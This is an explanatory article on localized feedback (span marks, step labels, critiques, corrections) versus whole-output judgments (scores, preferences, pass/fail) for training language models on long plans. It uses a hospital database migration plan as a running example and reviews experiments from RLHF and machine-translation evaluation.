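# Localized critiques and whole-output judgments as training signals for long, complex plans

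## Ways of giving feedback on a long plan

Developers train AI language models in two broad phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In the second, called post-training, developers shape how the model responds to requests, relying heavily on judgments of its outputs. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer.

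A reviewer can judge an output in two ways. Localized feedback applies to a particular place in the output, such as a phrase, a step or a line of code. A whole-output judgment is a single verdict on the entire output, given as a score, a preference between two outputs, or a pass or fail. The difference hardly matters for a two-sentence answer, but it matters a good deal for a long report, a software project or an operational plan. At that length, a single verdict doesn't show which of several hundred sentences led to it, while a reviewer who comments on one sentence may not notice that it conflicts with another ten pages later.

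### How a judgment changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. Before feedback can train the model, someone has to convert it into a signal for adjusting the parameters, and there are three common ways to do this.

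The simplest form of feedback is a good output for the model to imitate. The trainer adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write that output, token by token, in reply to the same request.

A preference pair consists of two outputs for one request, with a mark on the better one. The usual treatment, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, supposes that each output has a hidden score r and that the chance of a judge preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference:

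P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers use this formula to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. They adjust it until its scores make the choices people made as probable as possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes that the probability of both outputs can fall, with that of the rejected output falling further.

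The third conversion is a reward, a number that scores an output the model has just written. The number can come from a person, a program that checks the answer, or a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many outputs, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-reward outputs more likely and those of low-reward outputs less likely. Because a reward model only approximates human judgment, trainers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

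*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary RLHF as giving the whole reward to the last token and zero to every earlier token. The algorithm must then estimate which of perhaps thousands of tokens deserve credit or blame, a problem known as credit assignment. With localized feedback, a person does part of that work.

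The same feedback can be turned into different training signals. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who edits an email that a model drafted. The trainer can have the model imitate the edited version, treat the edited version as preferred to the draft, or use the amount of editing as a negative reward. These methods rest on different assumptions. Imitation makes sense only if the edited email is good, and users often stop editing well short of the best version. The preference pair requires only that the edited email is better than the draft.

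### A plan with four flaws

As a running example, suppose a hospital asks a model for a 12-step plan to move its patient records from an old database to a new system. The staff have 48 hours, from Friday 20:00 to Sunday 20:00. Each step is one task, and the tasks run one after another. The plan allows 5 hours for each task, which is reasonable for each one. Some steps also set rules that apply at specific times, whichever task is under way.

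Step 2 backs up the old database onto the same disk that holds it, so one disk failure would destroy both the database and the backup. This flaw is local, meaning that anyone who reads step 2 alone can see it.

Step 3 exports the records and makes the old database read-only from Friday 20:00 so that they don't change in the meantime. Step 8 trains the emergency department on the new system and has it register patients in the old database until Sunday noon. Each arrangement is sensible, but the steps contradict each other because the department couldn't register anyone from Friday evening.

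Twelve tasks of 5 hours each take 60 hours, so the work would end on Monday at 08:00. The total overruns by 12 hours, even though no single task is allotted too much time.

Finally, the plan omits a step for restoring the old system if the move fails. There is a backup, but nobody is assigned to decide whether the move has failed or to bring back the old database.

The last three are interaction flaws, which arise only from how two or more parts combine, though each part passes when a reviewer checks it alone. The omission is a borderline case because the problem is a missing part. It still qualifies, since the missing step matters only because of what the other steps do to the hospital's records.

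### Seven forms of feedback

A reviewer of this plan could respond in any of seven ways, four of them localized and three not.

| Form | What the reviewer of the hospital plan does | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Span | Marks the words "on the same disk" in step 2 as an error | A reward or penalty at that place, or a preference for a rewritten passage |
| Step label | Marks step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect | Training data for a reward model that scores each step |
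| Critique | Writes that step 8 needs a database which step 3 has frozen | The model revises its plan, then learns to write the revision unprompted |
| Correction | Rewrites step 2 so that the backup goes to a separate server | A text to imitate, a preference pair or a cost |
| Score | Gives the plan 2 out of 5 | A reward, directly or through a reward model |
| Preference | Picks this plan over another | Training data for a reward model, or direct training on the pair |
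| Pass or fail | Fails the plan | A reward of 1 or 0, or training data for a reward model that predicts success |

Wu and colleagues record each span as an error type, a start token and an end token. They train a separate reward model for each type of error and place each reward at the end of the segment it concerns. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) instead have reviewers mark passages they like or dislike and give reasons. The model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time from left to right, and each new version forms a preference pair with the version before it. The researchers caution that the versions in between may be internally inconsistent. In the hospital plan, for example, a reviewer might dislike the freeze in step 3, and the model might postpone it to Sunday noon. The emergency department could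 work again, but the export on Saturday morning would now miss every patient who arrives after it. The pair would still teach the model to prefer the new version.

Step labels come mainly from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were ambiguous or subtly misleading. Training on such labels is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which uses only a label for the final result. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step, so for a wrong solution, both methods show that there is a mistake, but process supervision also shows where the first one is. Stopping at the first error works well for a derivation, where later lines usually inherit it, but less well for a plan. A reviewer who stopped at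 the badly placed backup in step 2 would never reach the contradiction in step 8.

A critique describes in ordinary language what is wrong and often where. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reviewers write two to ten sentences on an answer, starting with a set phrase that rates it from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. The first sentence therefore scores the whole output, and the rest often gives localized feedback. Wang and colleagues want the rest because a low mark for factual correctness on an answer of several thousand words does not show where the mistakes are.

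Critiques are available during training, but the eventual user will want a good plan on the first attempt, without a reviewer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to train for this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. In the first, the model revises its output using the critique, and training then makes good revisions more likely as responses to the original request alone. In the second, the model learns to predict the critique.

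A correction replaces the faulty part. Wang and colleagues have a separate group of people edit each answer to follow the critiques. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes corrections, which cover a small number of steps, from demonstrations, which nearly always cover much more, often a whole episode. For the hospital, a demonstration would be a complete plan that the reviewer wrote from scratch.

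For whole-output feedback, trainers use preferences more often than scores. Reviewers may rate how strongly they prefer one output on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the rating to better or worse before training. The preferred output need not be good. A plan that overran by 6 hours would be preferred to this one and still not meet the hospital's needs. Song and colleagues describe a preference or a pass-or-fail label as a single bit of information per attempt, and the theory of local labels and final verdicts refines that count.

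Pass-or-fail labels can look more local than they are. An outcome reward model makes a prediction at every token, but a developer trains it by copying the whole output's label onto all of them. If the hospital plan failed, every token in its first step would be labeled "fail", even though that step didn't cause the failure.

Developers can also break a score into a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks separately to grade the output. For example, one item might be "The plan includes a way back to the old system." A rubric item is specific but not localized, since it concerns a property of the plan and need not point to any place in it.

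### What a reviewer can see

How many of the four flaws a reviewer can mark depends on how much of the plan the reviewer has in view.

| Flaw | One step at a time, no memory of the others | Each step with all earlier steps | The whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local flaw: backup on the same disk | Yes, at step 2 | Yes, at step 2 | Yes, at step 2 |
| Contradiction: frozen database still in use | No | Yes, at step 8 | Yes, at step 3, step 8 or both |
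| Overrun total: 60 hours in a 48-hour window | No | Only with a running total, at step 10 | Yes, for the plan as a whole |
| Omission: no way back | No | Not before the last step | Yes, for the plan as a whole |

A reviewer who remembers the freeze in step 3 can mark step 8 as incorrect for contradicting it, and the result is an ordinary step label. Reward models for steps can in principle do the same because, in Lambert's account, they score each step given the request and all the steps before it. "Local" can therefore refer to where the reviewer puts the mark or to how much the reviewer has read before making it. A mark on a single step can catch a contradiction only if the reviewer has also read the step it contradicts.

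The choice of step 8 is still somewhat arbitrary. The hospital could equally well repair step 3, and if the plan had listed the two steps in the opposite order, the reviewer would have blamed the freeze. Blaming a single step for the overrun is even more arbitrary. A reviewer keeping a running total would first notice the problem at step 10, because the window closes during that step. But step 10 takes no longer than any other step, so it would be a mistake for a model to learn from this critique to shorten tenth steps.

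An omission can't be tied to a particular passage, so Wu and colleagues let reviewers mark irrelevant or false passages as spans but record missing information only against the whole output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts feedback as belonging to a whole episode only if it requires the whole episode. By that test, the verdict on the missing way back is a whole-output judgment, unlike the complaint about step 8, because nobody can give it before reading to the end.

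### Two quantities to compare

Forms of feedback can be compared by how much they improve the model's later, unassisted outputs for each hour that people spend reading and judging. Hours are a fairer unit than labels because a reviewer who has read the plan once can leave one verdict or ten marks. Reviewers' time is also the expensive part of collecting feedback. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than one cent. He adds that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model judgments are consistent but more biased, so AI feedback does not simply replace human feedback.

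The other measure is the share of interaction flaws (contradictions, overruns and omissions) in the reviewed outputs that the reviewers' feedback does not reflect. For the hospital plan, a reviewer who sees one step at a time misses all three. Feedback can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. For example, after single-step reviews of a thousand such plans, a model might quickly learn never to store a backup beside its original, but continue to freeze databases that an emergency department still needs.

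## Marking spans in long answers

Two experiments collected span marks and whole-answer preferences for the same task and timed the reviewers. In both, the model trained using the marks did better, but the two training methods also differed in other ways.

### Three types of error, three reward models

In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a model far smaller than today's assistants, to answer ambiguous factual questions in about 100 words, using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. They first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. Then 15 crowd workers reviewed one of the model's answers to each of about 2,850 further training questions.

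The workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were false or unsupported by the passages. They recorded missing information for the answer as a whole. Then they rewrote the answer to fix these problems.

When two workers reviewed the same answer, they seldom marked exactly the same words. They agreed much more often on larger units. For 83% of sub-sentences (stretches between commas or semicolons) they agreed on whether the text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and for 92% of sentences on whether there was a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models to judge text in units of those sizes. The relevance model scores each sub-sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it does, the factual model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model produces one score for the whole answer. This formula combines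 them into a reward for the token at position t:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1[t = T(k, j)] · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log(P(a_t | s_t) / P₀(a_t | s_t))

Here k runs over the three reward models and j over the segments that model k scores. T(k, j) is the position of the last token in segment j. The bracket equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so the model receives the reward R_k for a segment of answer y to question x, multiplied by a weight w_k, where the segment ends. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It compares the probability P that the current model gives to token a_t, after the text so far s_t, with the starting model's probability P₀ for the same token.

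The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose a sentence has two clauses separated by a comma, and the second is irrelevant to the question and contains a false date. The token at the comma gets +0.3 because the first clause is relevant. The token at the full stop gets −0.3 for the irrelevant clause and −0.5 for the false sentence, for a total of −0.8. In ordinary RLHF, a single reward at the end of the answer would have to reflect all of these judgments.

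Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model on pairs of sampled answers rather than on marked spans. They ranked the answers by how well each covered the passage sentences used in the workers' corrected answer. This model was important because workers found missing information in 75% of the answers. Removing the completeness reward made answers shorter and less complete. When the researchers removed the relevance reward instead, answers grew from about 102 words to 179 because the model copied long stretches of the passages. The method that beat whole-answer preferences therefore included a whole-answer judgment. It was hardly tested on contradictions, since incoherence made up only about 1% of the errors that workers labelled.

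### What six minutes bought

Workers took about 6 minutes per question to give either kind of feedback. For span feedback, a worker read one answer, marked it, pointed out passage sentences containing information the answer had left out, and wrote a corrected version. For preference feedback, a worker read four answers and judged all six pairs. An hour produced either ten marked and corrected answers or 60 comparisons among 40 answers. Wu and colleagues gathered both kinds of feedback on the same questions, so the two trained models required about the same number of worker hours, and a developer with a fixed budget can compare them fairly.

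On 200 test questions, workers rated the span-trained model's answer better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the other 45%. That is 61 wins against 49 losses, and if wins and losses were equally likely, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. The result for completeness was clearer, with 39 wins against 19 losses. The preference-trained model made fewer factual errors than the starting model but more errors of relevance, repetition and coherence. The span-trained model did better than the preference-trained model on both groups of errors.

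One likely reason is that overall preferences were hard to learn. The preference reward model picked the better answer in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, while the completeness model reached 70.9%. But a formula had ranked the completeness pairs, and it was probably more consistent than the overall impressions people used to rank the preference pairs.

A separate experiment on toxic text more cleanly isolates the effect of reward location. A program called Perspective scored text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In one version of training, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. Adding up the sentence rewards cancels the intermediate scores, so the total differs from the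 single reward only by a constant. Both versions therefore reward the same result and differ in where the reward arrives.

Wu and colleagues recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic of four outputs for each prompt, then averaged these scores. The average was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, and toxicity fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The sentence-reward run used a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, which by itself tends to lower toxicity, but its text was also more fluent. No person marked anything in this experiment, and the texts were at most 48 tokens long. The experiment shows that training works better when the reward indicates where the fault is, provided that somebody or something can locate it reliably.

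### From marks to preference pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues turned marked spans into training data without a reward model. They had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, then sampled two answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Four reviewers highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. Across 277 answers, they marked 1,303 disliked spans but only 145 liked ones.

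The same Llama model then repaired the disliked spans one at a time, so an answer a0 with three such spans would become a1, then a2, then a3. A trainer can use this chain in several ways. Stepwise training uses every neighbouring pair (a1 over a0, a2 over a1, a3 over a2), full-rewrite training uses only a3 over a0, and first-edit training uses only a1 over a0.

Judges compared the resulting models' answers to new questions, and CH-Wang and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings. A 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds that the higher-rated model's answer is preferred. The 95% intervals are for the difference between each model's rating and the best model's.

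| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Distance from best | Elo, GPT-4 judge | Distance from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Final rewrites, as texts to imitate | 0 | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Preferences between two sampled answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edit over original | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
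| Final rewrite over original | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | best | 1629 | best |

With human judges, stepwise training scored 169 points higher than training on ordinary preferences, so it should win about 73% of head-to-head comparisons. The interval for this lead only just excludes zero, as expected with 263 human comparisons across seven models and 40 questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was larger, at 253 points over 2,898 comparisons.

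### How much of the gain comes from the marks

CH-Wang and colleagues trained the preference baseline directly from the original Llama, but trained the edit-based versions from a Llama that had first learned to imitate the final rewrites. They left this step out of the baseline, reasoning that final rewrites don't exist in a preference-only setting. The step probably gave the edit-based versions only a small advantage, since imitation alone left the rating roughly unchanged (1377 against 1383). It could still have helped indirectly by making the rewritten style more familiar to the model before preference training began.

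A more serious problem is that the edit-based methods also drew information from the rewriting model, Llama. When a reviewer marks a passage as "too wordy", Llama writes the better version. A language model asked to revise its own answer without any marks might also improve it. The experiment didn't test this, or test marks made by another model, so we can't tell how many of the 169 points depended on a person's highlights.

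The number of pairs is a poor measure of what the reviewers contributed. Marking two answers in full yields 10.4 pairs on average, while a plain preference yields one, and CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per pair. They also warn against simply counting pairs, and their own results support this. Going from 277 stepwise pairs to 1,303 added 14 points, well within the margin of error. Neighbouring pairs from one chain share most of their text and come from a single reading by one person, so they carry much less information than the same number of separate judgments.

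Reviewers agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that they never asked reviewers to mark every fault, so two reviewers with different marks might well endorse each other's. That is a reasonable defence of the marks as complaints, but it also means that reviewers did not necessarily approve of the passages they left unmarked. A trainer who treated those passages as approved would be teaching the model judgments that the reviewers had not made.

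### When a local repair breaks something else

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that some half-revised answers may deserve a lower reward than the text before them, because half-revised answers can be inconsistent. In those cases the repair has created an interaction flaw, as postponing the database freeze did in the hospital plan.

Some flaws are hard to repair because of how the chains are built. The rewriting model may adjust the words around a span, but an automatic check discards any chain in which a step changes several separate places. For the hospital plan, this check would tend to reject a step that moved both the freeze and the export. The list of 19 reasons for disliking a span includes needless repetition but not contradiction of another part of the answer. Reviewers could also record what they disliked about the whole answer, but the rewriting model did not receive those comments.

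Full-rewrite training uses only the first and last versions in the chain, so it avoids the half-revised ones. In the table it does about as well as stepwise training. It also offers some protection against a failure seen with DPO, which sometimes broke down completely on stepwise pairs, where the two texts are nearly identical. For the edit-based methods, the researchers ended up using a DPO variant designed for such pairs.

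### Whether giving reasons is cheap

Reviewers took 455 seconds on average to mark and judge a pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a preference alone. In the extra 36 seconds, they made about ten highlights and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which leaves 3.5 seconds per highlight. That is barely enough time for the clicking, so the marking probably took up some of the time reviewers would otherwise have spent deliberating over the preference.

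CH-Wang and colleagues cite an older paper as also finding that stating reasons adds little burden. In that paper, *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to highlight the phrases that justified the verdict. Highlighting added far more than 9% to the time. Per kilobyte of text, the four people they timed took about 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long as when they gave only the verdict. Zaidan and colleagues called this a low overhead because each person marked 5 to 11 phrases per review, and because doing both jobs at once was faster than doing them separately.

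The two findings are easier to reconcile when the added time is compared in minutes rather than percentages. Judging a film review without highlighting took between half a minute and two minutes, and highlighting added between half a minute and two and a half minutes. Comparing two difficult answers took seven minutes, so an extra half minute was a small share of the total. A long plan takes far longer to read, so marking flaws that a reviewer has already noticed should take an even smaller share. Neither experiment measured how long it takes to search for flaws that a reviewer would otherwise have missed.

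Zaidan and colleagues also showed how to learn from the highlights. From each review they made contrast copies, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of its verdict on the copy. For a positive review x, a contrast copy v and the classifier's weights w, the condition is

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

where μ sets how large the drop in confidence should be. It is much the same idea as a preference pair whose two texts differ in one passage.

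With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. It is more useful to compare results for the same amount of reviewers' time. If highlighting doubles the time per review, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 plain ones, and they gave 89.3% accuracy against 88.5%. That is a difference of less than two reviews on a test set of 200, so the two methods were about equally good. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews gave 89.2% in three quarters of the time. For the slowest person, who needed 4.5 times the usual effort, highlighting everything would have been a poor use of time.

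### Feedback that users give anyway

Few developers now pay people to mark spans on a large scale. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) treats the work of Wu and colleagues as an early proof of concept whose annotation is too laborious for the amount of data in modern training. It describes later methods in which a language model marks the good and bad spans. Span labels can also come from the behaviour of people using a model for their own purposes.

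*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) used conversations between senior software engineers and a coding assistant. An engineer's next message often shows whether the assistant's last reply was good. For example, "no, revert it" is a rejection, while moving straight on to a new request suggests approval. A language model used these cues to label 535,737 rounds from 125,528 conversations. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

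The team then trained on the positive and negative spans with Span-KTO, which makes good spans more probable than they were under the starting model and bad spans less probable, without needing to pair good spans with bad ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, the trained model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% after plain imitation of the same conversations. Each span is the assistant's entire response to one request, which may involve many edits and commands, so its label is local within the conversation but applies to the response as a whole.

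How the trainer used the negative labels made a large difference. Plain imitation averaged 41.8% over three related benchmarks. Leaving out the negative spans lowered the average to 37.2%, while reducing their weight by a fifth raised it to 44.4%. Dropping every failed conversation brought no significant gain. These results don't show that local labels work better than whole-conversation ones, because the Qwen Team only discarded the failed conversations and did not train the model to avoid them, whereas Span-KTO trains the model to avoid bad spans.

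Users who edit a model's draft show more precisely where the problems are than users who merely complain. Misra and colleagues tested ways to train on such edits, using a language model to play the user. "Strong" users revised a summary to meet all of their hidden preferences, while "weak" users addressed only some of them. The researchers then measured how much a strong user still had to change after training, relative to the length of the draft. On summaries, the untrained model scored about 0.94. With edits from strong users, imitating the edited text lowered this to 0.54, while DPO on pairs of draft and edit raised it to 1.08. With edits from weak users, imitation hardly helped (0.93) and DPO did a little better (0.83). Training on both objectives at once gave 0.21 with strong users' edits and 0.36 with weak users' edits. On emails, though, DPO did better than imitation with both kinds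 of user, so a developer can't choose between the two methods just by how thorough the edits are.

A correct edit can also teach a model the wrong lesson. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters in which a model had drafted the notes, and estimates that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one addition with no support in the model's inputs. For example, if a doctor adds a test result that the model had no access to, a model trained to imitate her edit learns to make up test results.

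To measure the effect, Jeong and colleagues had a language model simulate edits to hospital summaries, using content from summaries that clinicians had written. Training three small models on all the edits made their summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Using a language model to find and undo the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this damage and kept much of the improvement. In a small check, nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital admissions. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on all the edits. When the model was trained on the filtered edits instead, its summary was at least as well supported as the original model's in nine cases.

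Undoing edits one at a time is also a local repair. It could restore an old diagnosis while keeping the treatment the doctor chose for the new one, and checking each statement against the patient's records might not reveal the mismatch.

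## Marking errors and scoring whole translations

Translation researchers have compared local marks with overall scores under more controlled conditions than those in the experiments on long answers. Several groups of annotators can judge the same translations by different methods, and the source text limits what counts as an error. But most of these researchers want to find the best translation system, and few train a system with the judgments. Their work therefore shows how accurate and repeatable each kind of judgment is, but provides less evidence about what a model learns from it.

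Much of the data comes from WMT, an annual conference where companies and research groups submit translation systems for people to evaluate. In the 2026 evaluation, annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

### Three ways to judge a translation

In Direct Assessment, an annotator reads a segment (a sentence or a paragraph) beside its translation and gives the translation one score from 0 to 100. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) uses only local marks. Professional translators mark every error, assign it to a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and rate it as major or minor. They don't give an overall score. Instead, a formula adds up the errors:

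score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method, ESA, that combines the two. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, without a category, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. Omissions have no words to mark, so the interface adds a "missing" tag to the end of each segment, and annotators mark that instead.

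The MQM formula penalizes longer texts because it adds up errors without adjusting for length. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a segment that scores −10 for two major errors. Repeating both the source text and its translation lowers the score to −20, although the quality hasn't changed. By the same arithmetic, a 40-page plan with ten minor errors (−10) would rank below a one-page plan with one fatal mistake (−5).

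Dividing the error count by length does not clearly solve the problem. In the ESA data, the annotator's overall score correlated at −0.52 with the number of major errors in a segment, but at only −0.37 with the number per unit of length. The formula's weights were also close to those implied by the annotators' overall scores, which were best fit by counting a major error as 4.8 minor ones. But these segments averaged only 18 words, and the length problem grows with longer texts.

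### What the overall score adds to the marks

Kocmi and colleagues tested the methods on 13 sets of English–German translations, 12 from machines and one from a human translator. Each set covered the same 207 segments. They hired 28 annotators: eight bilingual speakers for one run of ESA, ten translators for a second run, and ten experienced MQM annotators for a new run of MQM. Their reference was WMT's earlier, more thorough MQM annotation of the same translations. They also had WMT's Direct Assessment scores.

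The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the segments from best to worst matched the reference ranking. A Kendall's tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Errors marked per segment | Agreement with reference (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| ESA, run 1: overall score | 0.45 | 0.227 |
| ESA, run 1: score computed from the marks | 0.45 | 0.170 |
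| ESA, run 2: overall score | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| ESA, run 2: score computed from the marks | 1.00 | 0.236 |
| New MQM run: score computed from the marks | 0.53 | 0.189 |
| Direct Assessment: overall score | None | 0.209 |

In both runs of ESA, annotators' overall scores agreed better with the reference than scores computed from the same annotators' error marks. This is surprising because the reference is itself a sum of error marks made by experts.

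This is probably because annotators noticed more than they marked. In the first run, they made fewer than one mark for every two segments, so many segments had no marks and the formula gave them all zero. Annotators could still separate these segments with the overall score. For example, the ESA tutorial tells them to give about 70 to an unnatural translation in which no particular word is wrong. In the second run, annotators marked twice as many errors, and the advantage of the overall score shrank from 0.057 to 0.014, an advantage small enough that it could easily be chance.

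Kocmi and colleagues also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, but marked the planted words in only 56%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because an annotator who missed the damage might still score that version lower by chance. If that happened half the time, annotators noticed the damage in about 72% of cases, still well above 56%. A model trained only on the marks would learn nothing from errors that annotators noticed but didn't mark. MQM annotators, who gave no overall score, marked the planted words in 76% of cases.

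ESA was also quicker than MQM. The median time per segment, averaged across annotators, was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM. There are no comparable times for Direct Assessment because WMT collected those scores separately. Scoring after marking agreed better with the reference than scoring alone (0.227 and 0.250 against 0.209), but a plain score presumably takes less time, and averaging several plain scores also reduces noise. It isn't clear from the experiment whether an hour is better spent marking and scoring or collecting more plain scores.

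The choice between a score and a formula can also change which system ranks first. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) derives both kinds of score from one set of annotations and reports that different scoring methods produce inconsistent rankings.

### Why annotators seldom repeat their marks

Two months later, Kocmi and colleagues asked some of the annotators to repeat their work. The MQM annotators marked an error overlapping one of their earlier marks in 29.3% of cases, even though a single shared character counted as an overlap. In 8.4% of cases, they also chose the same severity and detailed category. Different people do not agree well either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 score of at most 0.51 for the overlap between human rounds of marking. F1 combines the shares of each round's marks that also appear in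 the other, and 1 means complete agreement.

Overall scores vary too. The ESA annotators' scores correlated at only 0.403 with those they had given two months earlier. People are more consistent over shorter periods. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive ESA* that when the same translation appeared twice in one ESA campaign, an annotator's two scores differed by an average of 5.9 points out of 100, while scores from two different annotators differed by 15.9.

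The low overlap between marks could mean that annotators change their minds about what counts as an error, or that they find only some of the errors on each reading. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these explanations. The researchers gave professional translators segments that already had MQM marks and let them delete, change or add marks. The table shows what the translators did with marks from three sources, as a percentage of the existing marks.

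| Source of the existing marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, Chinese–English | 81.3 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 30.1 |
| The same person, English–German | 83.4 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 41.0 |
| Another person, Chinese–English | 61.9 | 12.8 | 25.3 | 59.2 |
| Another person, English–German | 67.3 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 54.6 |
| A model, Chinese–English | 48.0 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 173.8 |
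| A model, English–German | 47.5 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 202.1 |

People kept more than 80% of their own marks and added 30% to 41% more. They also kept most of the marks someone else had made. This supports CH-Wang and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers who mark different spans in a chatbot's answer might still endorse each other's marks. Much of the disagreement comes from errors that one person overlooked, so the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a passage is correct.

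Some annotators, however, accept false marks. In one document per language pair, Riley and colleagues took words that three people had left unmarked and marked them as major errors. Annotators kept 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, and one person kept 78.8%. The rates at which people kept real marks are therefore probably somewhat inflated.

A second pass still seems to improve the marks. Character-level F1 was 0.31 to 0.35 between two people working from scratch, and 0.36 to 0.39 when both sets of marks had been through a second pass. Riley and colleagues used different people for each set, so the agreement didn't rise merely because one person had copied another. But the gain is modest for a procedure that requires a second reading.

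Inconsistent marks also make it harder to train a model to find errors. When the developers of Cohere's translation model trained an error detector on human marks alone, it was only marginally better than the baseline. *North Small Translate* (2026) suggests inconsistent marking as a possible cause. The team used marks from a strong language model instead.

### Letting a model mark first

Annotators spend much of their time searching for errors, so a model could do the first search. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used a system based on GPT-4 to mark likely errors. Annotators then corrected the marks and gave the overall score themselves.

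The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but the time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52. Annotators ended up with more than three times as many marks per segment, 1.63 instead of 0.45. Whether this doubles the value of an hour of annotation depends on how many of the extra marks are right. The model alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, so most of the final marks probably began as its suggestions.

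Annotators still looked for errors that the model had not marked. When the researchers planted errors and kept them out of the model's marks, annotators marked the damaged words in 71% of cases, compared with 56% under ordinary ESA. However, they lowered the overall score less often, in 76% of cases rather than 86%. The Spearman correlation between two annotators' overall scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. Part of this increase may come from both annotators having seen the same suggestions, which would also make them agree on the model's mistakes. The assisted evaluation ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and the researchers warn that a marking model may favour systems built on the same language model.

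The saving was clearer for segments where the model found no errors. These made up 23.8% of the total, and the annotators also found no errors in 88% of them. Leaving them out would save almost a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of systems.

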